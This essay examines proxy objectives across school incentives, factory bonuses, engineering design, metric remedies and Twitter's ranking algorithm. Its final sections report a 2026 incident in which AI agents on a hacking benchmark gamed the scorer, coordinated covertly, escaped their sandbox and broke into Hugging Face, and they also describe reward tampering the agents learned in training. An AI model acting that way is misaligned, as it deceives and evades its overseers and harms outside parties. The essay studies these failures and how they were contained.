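| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations | yes |
| Pupils sitting the district exams | +7.0 percentage points | yes |
| Score on the district exams | +0.14 standard deviations | only at the 10% level |
| Score on the unrewarded exams | −0.02 standard deviations | no |
| Exam preparation sessions | +7.4 percentage points | yes |
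| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 percentage points | no |
| Teachers present at school | +0.2 percentage points | no |

About two-thirds of the improvement in the prize formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. If seven more pupils per hundred sit the exams and score 38, roughly the average, instead of the 15 assigned to absent pupils, the school's average rises by 1.6 points even if nobody has learned anything. The penalty for absent pupils may have protected weak pupils, but it also gave teachers an easier way to win than teaching better. Glewwe and colleagues found that pupils in the prize schools also did relatively better on the few hard multiple-choice questions in the unrewarded English exam, probably because preparation sessions had taught them never to leave an answer blank.

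Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes didn't change this. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed in the prize schools said they had set more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. The effect on scores under the prize formula was larger in the second year than in the first, when some teachers hadn't realised that absent pupils counted against them. This effect disappeared once the prizes stopped.

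The trial doesn't prove that the rewarded gains reflected no real learning, because the estimates are so imprecise that the difference between the effects on the two kinds of exam could be chance. Glewwe and colleagues also didn't find that anything got worse, though something should have if preparing for exams had replaced better teaching. They cite a trial in India by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, where bonuses raised scores on unfamiliar kinds of question and in subjects that earned no bonus. Rewarding the same sort of proxy can apparently do little for the full objective in one place and a fair amount in another.

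### Speed and quality in Chinese factories

Factory work makes the trade-off easier to see because both products and defects can be counted. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and wedging parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't record who had made them. During the experiment, hired inspectors secretly checked every product and traced each defect to a worker.

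In a study by Hong and colleagues, after a period of normal work, half the workers received a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Then the two groups swapped. Compared with normal work, output rose by about 9% with the letter and 26% with the bonus. The average defect rate was 0.9% in normal work, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. When the researchers compared each worker's own results, the bonus increased the defect rate by 72% relative to the letter, and the letter alone had no clear effect on it.

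Defects were rare to begin with, so a 72% increase is small in absolute terms. As a rough illustration, suppose a worker with the letter makes 100 units, of which 1.2 are faulty. With the bonus, the same worker makes about 116, of which 1.9 are faulty. The bonus therefore adds 15.5 good units and about 0.7 faulty ones. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory gains unless a faulty unit does more than about 24 times as much harm as a good one does good. That much harm seems unlikely for a wall clock but could be true of a burglar alarm. Hong and colleagues likewise found that output rose even after subtracting defects.

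The loss of quality appeared only among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 50% over normal work and nearly doubled their defect rate relative to the letter. Workers already paid per unit (a piece rate) increased output by only 5%, with no clear change in defects. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, also reports a statistically significant trade-off only for workers on flat wages. A likely explanation is that the piece-rate workers were already working almost as fast as they could. They may also have given up some quality long before the experiment, so their results don't show that piece rates are harmless.

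For workers on flat wages, the letter raised output by 21%, two-fifths of the bonus's effect, without a measurable loss of quality. It set no target and offered no money. This fits the idea that a weak incentive lets people use what they already know about the job, but an experiment of about three days can't show whether such a letter would still work after a year.

Workers seem to protect quality when someone can trace it to them. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories. Managers could observe the quality of the work in that experiment, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. Hong and colleagues also describe a study of a firm that paid fitters for each car windscreen they installed but made them replace faulty ones at their own cost. Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid the referees of an economics journal to submit reports on time.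 The referees worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were no worse. But their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know their names, got slightly shorter.

Published scores can have similar effects to bonuses, but most of the evidence comes from studies without random assignment. Glewwe and colleagues cite an estimate by Koretz that a Kentucky programme which rewarded schools for results raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, and scores on a separate test by much less. Figlio and Winicki found that school districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on the days of important tests. The evidence from healthcare is mixed. Hong and colleagues list Lu's 2012 study of nursing homes among those that give some support to the multitask model, but Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal found that paying American medical groups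 for performance had no noticeable effect on either rewarded or unrewarded kinds of quality.

### How an engineering programme divides its goal

Nostalgebraist argues from engineering, where a component with a poorly chosen objective is often a routine problem. Large programmes are a harder test of this argument than a single machine-learning model, because hundreds of teams may each work on a part whose value depends on all the others.

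Engineers usually turn the goal into requirements. The designers of a satellite start with what it has to do, such as relaying a certain amount of data for 15 years. From this they work out how much the whole satellite can weigh, how much power it can use and how often it can fail. They then divide those totals among the components, so the radio team might be given limits of 50 kilograms and 200 watts for its unit. The team can work without knowing anything about the solar panels, and anyone can check whether it has succeeded by weighing the unit and measuring the power it draws.

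If the radio team has a fixed limit of 50 kilograms, it must get a 51-kilogram radio down to 50 at almost any price, but then has no reason to remove another kilogram, even if doing so would cost very little and let the satellite carry more fuel. If the radio is under the limit, the team may even add weight to make it cheaper. The antenna team may be spending $50,000 to remove a kilogram when the radio team could remove one for $5,000, and neither team would know.

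Uncertainty makes fixed limits more expensive. Suppose the satellite has 20 components, and each team's forecast of its final weight has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. To have a 95% chance of meeting its own limit, each team must aim 3.3 kilograms below it, or 66 kilograms in total. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so a shared reserve of 15 kilograms would give the whole satellite the same 95% chance. The teams are therefore paying to remove about 51 kilograms unnecessarily. Even then, the chance that all 20 meet their separate limits is only 36%, so the programme will probably have to redesign something or grant an exception.

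### A local score in place of a limit

Some aerospace engineers, including Paul Collopy and Peter Hollingsworth, have argued for an alternative called *value-driven design*. It begins with a formula for the value of the whole system, such as the profit a satellite will earn over its life. Engineers then calculate how sensitive that value is to each property of each component, and use those sensitivities to give every team a local score.

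Suppose each extra kilogram on the satellite reduces its lifetime profit by $16,000, because it leaves less room for fuel. Every kilogram of radio also needs a quarter of a kilogram of bracket to hold it, so a kilogram of radio costs the programme 1.25 × $16,000 = $20,000. A similar calculation for power gives $3,000 per watt. For a radio that weighs *m* kilograms, draws *p* watts and costs *k* dollars to build, the team's score is

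−20,000*m* − 3,000*p* − *k*.

The team has three possible designs. The last column is the score without its minus sign, so lower is better.

| Design | Weight | Power | Cost to build | Total cost to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 kg | 200 W | $1,000,000 | $2,600,000 |
| B | 42 kg | 205 W | $1,050,000 | $2,505,000 |
| C | 45 kg | 190 W | $1,060,000 | $2,530,000 |

Under the fixed requirements, the team chooses A, the cheapest design that passes. Design C would also pass and save the programme $70,000 overall, but the team has no reason to spend an extra $60,000 on it. Design B is the best of all but fails because it draws 5 watts too many. With the local score, the team chooses B without knowing anything about fuel or solar panels.

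This works for the same reason that a price can coordinate parts sharing a resource, and it has similar limits. The sensitivities hold only for small changes. If the radio and several other components become much lighter, another kilogram may matter less, so someone has to recalculate the prices. If the satellite becomes light enough for a smaller rocket, the saving may jump by millions, which no price per kilogram can express. The rocket also has a maximum load, so someone still has to keep a shared reserve below it.

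Someone also has to write the formula for the whole system. That is plausible for a commercial satellite, whose owner mostly wants profit. For a rescue helicopter, the formula would have to weigh lives against money, and the people who commissioned the aircraft might disagree about how to do that or might not have thought about it.

The multitask model suggests that a local score may also draw attention away from properties it omits. The radio team's score, for example, includes weight, power and cost but not how easily a technician can find a fault. Under fixed requirements, engineers who have met their limits can use their spare time on such properties. With a local score, they can always gain by removing another gram instead. Value-driven design is therefore clearly better when the formula covers nearly everything that matters, but otherwise the cruder fixed requirements may do less harm,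 just as a fixed wage can do less harm than a bonus.

### Manheim's remedies and what they cost

In his 2018 reply to nostalgebraist, Manheim mentioned mitigations without naming them, but elsewhere in the thread under abramdemski and Garrabrant's post he offered readers a draft paper about them. The draft became *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim 2020). *Building Less Flawed Metrics* is more about people and organisations than machines. Manheim writes in it, much as nostalgebraist might have, that "Metric design is an engineering problem, and good solutions involve both science and art."

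The paper recommends starting with the goal, because no measure can capture a goal that is incoherent or that nobody understands. It then advises designers to work out what causes success and to imagine how people might exploit each proposed measure before using it. Imagining these exploits takes few resources, but it can lead to too many rules. If a school counts only classroom hours, teachers may neglect their lesson plans. If it also prescribes hours of planning and hours of discussion with colleagues, teachers can no longer choose whichever would help their pupils most.

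Manheim also describes changes to the measure itself.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Use several measures | Fewer parts of the goal count for nothing | Each measure brings its own loopholes, and people may not know what to focus on |
| Keep the measure secret | People can't aim at it | Secrecy wears off with use and can seem unfair |
| Choose the weights afterwards | Evaluators can ignore measures that people have gamed | Feedback comes late, and evaluators may play favourites |
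| Make part of the reward random | Gaming pays less | The reward fits the goal less well and can seem unfair |
| Ask for human judgement | Judges notice things that numbers miss | It takes time and encourages flattery |
| Reward a minimum standard | People have less reason to push the measure to extremes | People may stop trying once they reach it |
| Use the measure only for diagnosis | Managers get a warning without creating a reward | Someone may later turn it into a target |

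He adds that measuring nothing is sometimes best, since a bad measure can be worse than none.

A fixed engineering requirement rewards meeting a minimum standard, and the radio team's indifference to weight savings below 50 kilograms is the complacency Manheim warns about. Value-driven design removes this complacency by bringing back the pressure to maximise, so engineers have to choose between the two problems. The better choice depends on how good the value formula is.

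Some of these remedies require people who already understand the goal. Manheim says that a secret measure works only if people have some idea of the goal apart from the measure, because otherwise the rewards seem arbitrary. A teacher who doesn't know what the inspector will check can still try to teach well, but a simple program has nothing to aim at if it doesn't know its score. Human judges also need to be able to recognise good work. These remedies close part of the gap by relying on knowledge that Manheim, in the 2018 argument, assumed the subsystem lacked. They should therefore work better for a capable subsystem than for a simple one, provided the capable one is willing to act on what it knows.

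### Repairs that lasted and repairs that didn't

The most convincing remedy in these studies is to make the quality of work traceable to the person who did it. Factory workers and journal referees seem to have neglected quality mainly where nobody could connect it to them. Making windscreen fitters pay for faulty work goes further by putting a price on quality, the missing part of the objective. Neither remedy required a general theory of how to convey goals, which supports nostalgebraist's view. But both needed someone who could recognise bad work and identify who had done it. This is easy when a windscreen cracks but harder in teaching, where a pupil's failure to learn to reason may not show for years.

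The Kenyan programme's penalty for absent pupils was meant to stop schools from pushing out weak pupils to raise their averages. It apparently worked, since dropping out didn't increase. The charity had also hoped that fewer pupils would drop out, but the dropout rate didn't fall. Teachers instead found that they could satisfy the rule by getting enrolled pupils to sit the exams, and most of the measured improvement came through this rule.

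Limits on airline crews' working hours show a similar problem. Regulators set a maximum to prevent exhaustion. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's observation that airlines then used the maximum as a target and scheduled crews as close to it as they could. Manheim suggests that some crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours, but he gives no figures. The rule still prevents the longest shifts, but it gives airlines no reason to protect an exhausted crew whose hours are within the limit, just as a weight limit gives the radio team no reason to save weight once its equipment is under the limit.

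A measure that carries no reward may later acquire one. Schools in England introduced a short phonics check for six-year-olds, which researchers found useful for identifying children who might struggle to read. According to Manheim, it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools, and added almost nothing to the assessments that schools already had. Payment rules can also distort doctors' diagnoses. If an American insurer pays for the treatment of panic disorder but not of generalised anxiety, a doctor who understands both the illness and the purpose of the record may still be tempted to record panic disorder so that the patient gets care.

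## Observation of deployed AI systems

Nostalgebraist proposed limiting what a component with a poor goal can affect. Two records from real systems come close to testing this remedy. One describes a program that only chose which posts people saw on Twitter, much like the component in nostalgebraist's example. The other describes AI agents that could write and run code, and that broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The agents were being tested and were not in public use, but they attacked a real company.

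### A component that only chooses posts

Twitter, now called X, offered users two timelines. One listed the newest tweets from the accounts they followed. The other came from a ranking algorithm, which in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or stay on it for at least two minutes. The algorithm used engagement as a proxy, which left out whether people were glad to have seen the tweet.

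*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's algorithmic timeline with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding the page. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Because users had chosen the accounts in the chronological timeline themselves, a preference for following angry people can't explain the differences between the timelines.

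The table gives those differences in standard deviations of the chronological timeline, so 0.47 means almost half of the usual spread.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
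| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter's experiments had nevertheless found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for users' overall preferences but a bad one for their preferences about political tweets.

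Milli and colleagues also tried a different proxy, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This timeline was less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new timeline also contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. So a proxy closer to what users wanted still left out something a designer might care about, which is whether people hear from those they disagree with. The researchers avoided most of this problem when they used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets. These results were exploratory and came from a very small pool of tweets, so a platform choosing from millions might get different ones.

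### Whether the narrow channel kept the harm small

Choosing and ordering ten tweets out of twenty takes about 39 bits, roughly the information in five typed letters. A ranker can't write a tweet, send an email or change its own code. One page also does little harm, since a reader who feels a bit angrier can close it. Nothing in the audit looks like a catastrophe, and in that respect it supports nostalgebraist.

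Even with a limit on each page, the total grows with use. Someone who opens the site ten times a day for a year receives about 143,000 bits of choices, or 18 kilobytes, and millions of other people receive their own. People who tweet may also learn that angry tweets get more readers and write more of them. Milli and colleagues point out that this would change the chronological timeline too, so their comparison could understate the algorithm's effect.

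It's unclear whether these effects last. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt after each tweet, and those feelings may fade. They cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, who measured hostility between political groups two weeks to three months after changing people's feeds and found no significant effect. Those experiments also couldn't detect what happens when people who post adapt to the algorithm. Milli and colleagues' sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

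The component harmed readers and the people they came to think worse of, some of whom may never have used Twitter. But the company got more of its users' time, and an engineer who looked only at its usage figures would have concluded that the component worked. Whether "not much could go wrong" with such a component therefore depends on whose objective is used to judge it.

The audit covers only one ranker, so it can't show how the harm varies with intelligence, but it does show that very little intelligence is needed to cause it. The algorithm had to predict engagement, which doesn't require a concept of anger. The chronological list was simpler and showed less anger, but it also ordered tweets by a different rule, so this comparison can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of the goal. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted, they changed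 only the goal, and the anger fell.

A superhuman ranker with the same inputs might still be worse. A feed ranker receives data on how each user responds to each page, whereas Nostalgebraist thought a component's task might need very little input. A very capable ranker could perhaps learn which sequence of posts, over months, turns a person into a heavier user. Nobody has observed this in the Twitter data, and the audit couldn't have detected it because it looked only at single moments.

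### What the agents had to do

The July 2026 incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no internet access and no contact with one another.

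In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on what happened. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers were from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

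Many of the tasks were impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Nobody meant to set impossible tasks, but any agent that worked honestly would fail them.

The instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI never built a check for this. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs, and could apparently have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the *scorer*, the automated program that marks each attempt, would check their transcripts and disqualify them, so they set out to fool that check.

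Although nobody enforced the rule, it stopped the agents from simply handing in the flags. Instead, they looked for a way to make cheating look legitimate. In the terms used for the Kenyan schools, they treated the rule as one more part of the formula.

### From cheating to breaking in

The agents found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages that OpenAI had provided for installing tools. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some took charge and handed out assignments. Agents also got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, including material related to such benchmarks. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used weaknesses in the company's systems to gain further access. About 700 agents took part in the attack,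 which reached parts of the company's production systems, private data and source code.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report similarly says they tried to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap because a record of an earlier attempt might show both the answer and how the scorer marked it.

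An agent that steals an answer passes one task, but an agent that learns to control the scorer can pass any task, so its score no longer depends on its work. This is the causal mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, in which someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to track, as if adding umbrellas instead of rain.

The transcripts suggest that the agents did consider their work cheating, although Fortune also raised the possibility that they may not have. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that kept using its stolen access but avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. A search of the transcripts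 found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents therefore knew enough of the full objective to stop, but mostly didn't adopt it. Many had already worked out that Hugging Face was off limits, so telling them would not have given them new information. The language models that submitted programming solutions they had recognised as wrong behaved similarly, but they couldn't harm anyone outside the test.

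Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a component that only maximises its own score. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempt, because the results would help the others. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but some had plenty of time left. Nobody had given the agents the goal of helping one another cheat. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which models learned to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, the models had also cooperated through improvised channels, and training had rewarded them for it.

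### How the agents widened their channel

The sandbox was meant to be a narrow output channel, but it had an opening so that agents could get the software packages they needed to do useful work. The agents found flaws in the service behind that opening. The channel's actual width therefore depended on how good the agents were at finding flaws, which was the ability the test was measuring. A feed ranker cannot widen its channel in a comparable way, because it returns an ordered list and does not run code of its own choosing.

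Nostalgebraist had acknowledged that an intelligent component might be harder to contain, but expected the designer's control over its output to help. OpenAI lost control of this environment despite having designed it.

OpenAI varied how long the agents could reason, and allowing more reasoning made them more likely to misbehave by joining the message board. Agents also misbehaved more on difficult tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This agrees with the laboratory finding that models turn to exploits when honest work gets too hard.

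These observations don't isolate the effect of capability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable size. Outsiders can't tell which model's agents were more prone to join without knowing how many of each OpenAI launched. A much weaker model couldn't have carried out the attack, but an equally capable one wouldn't necessarily have tried.

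OpenAI's review of the research model's training suggests another cause: a flawed reward had taught the model a habit of tampering with its surroundings, which it then brought to the test. Agents had sometimes earned rewards this way during training. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a hidden software library by testing how the library behaved. The agent found a way to read the library directly, copied it, and received full credit. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Such tampering became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

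### Ten weeks of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The table follows OpenAI's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving requests for files in the package store | |
| 26 May | Used the store to reach the internet | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
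| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided not to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and closed the flaws it knew about |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
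| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the test and realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

Containment came 69 days after the first request for a file. In the attack itself, agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. People reacted several times, but the agents were quicker. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regularly updated proxies doesn't cover a robot that outpaces the person correcting it.

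On 6 July, OpenAI closed the flaws it had found, but about a day after the tests restarted, agents were using another. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained had also switched loopholes, but the researchers knew every loophole in advance, whereas OpenAI was dealing with flaws that nobody had discovered before.

The problem with Twitter's ranker was harder to notice than to correct. Users could switch to the chronological timeline, and the company could have changed the ranking rule without interference from the ranker. But angry political tweets triggered no warning, and it took a survey to find out that users didn't want them. Platforms rarely collect such answers, so they mostly keep ranking by engagement.

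### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it has removed the package store from its research environment, is restricting the network connections that risky tests can use, and runs these tests in more strongly isolated machines. These changes limit the output channel more tightly, with several independent barriers so that one flaw is not enough to get past them. OpenAI also plans to use its own models to check the barriers continuously for weaknesses.

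OpenAI has also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. If the monitor reports something serious and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for.

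In preliminary experiments, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models use, which tell a model to stay within bounds. With this setup, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level. This is good evidence for nostalgebraist's view that engineers can often fix such problems without a general theory. It also suggests that the agents' failure to adopt what they knew was not a fixed trait.

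However, a hundredfold drop in the tendency might not reduce harm a hundredfold, because when agents can share discoveries, whether any of them misbehaves matters more than how many do. The drop would have left seven attackers instead of 700, but a single agent found both the exposed login details and the first way into Hugging Face's systems, and the others learned from its messages.

### What incident reports can't show

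Wijk and colleagues' findings suggest two very different rates of participation in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for a few hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. The rate among all agents is uncertain because OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands and did not publish the exact number. It would be 3.5% for 20,000 agents and 1% for 70,000. Most agents may have stayed away because they had an honest solution or because they never found the board, but the reports don't include the reason.

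OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. But its account of the preceding months shows that parts of this combination were already common enough to reinforce the behaviour in training. How often such a combination arises elsewhere is unknown, because companies don't publish reports on tests that went as planned.

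The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set its dates and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say they noted any important removals. The two sides agreed on seven questions, most of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The Decoder lists further questions that METR thinks a full investigation should answer, such as whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

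Incident reports are especially unhelpful for judging nostalgebraist's claim that engineers usually cope. The evidence for it would be components with imperfect goals that caused no trouble, and nobody investigates those. Incident reports can also miss failures, since Twitter's ranker would never have appeared in one. A fair estimate would require applying something like Milli and colleagues' method to many ordinary components, chosen before anyone knew which had failed.
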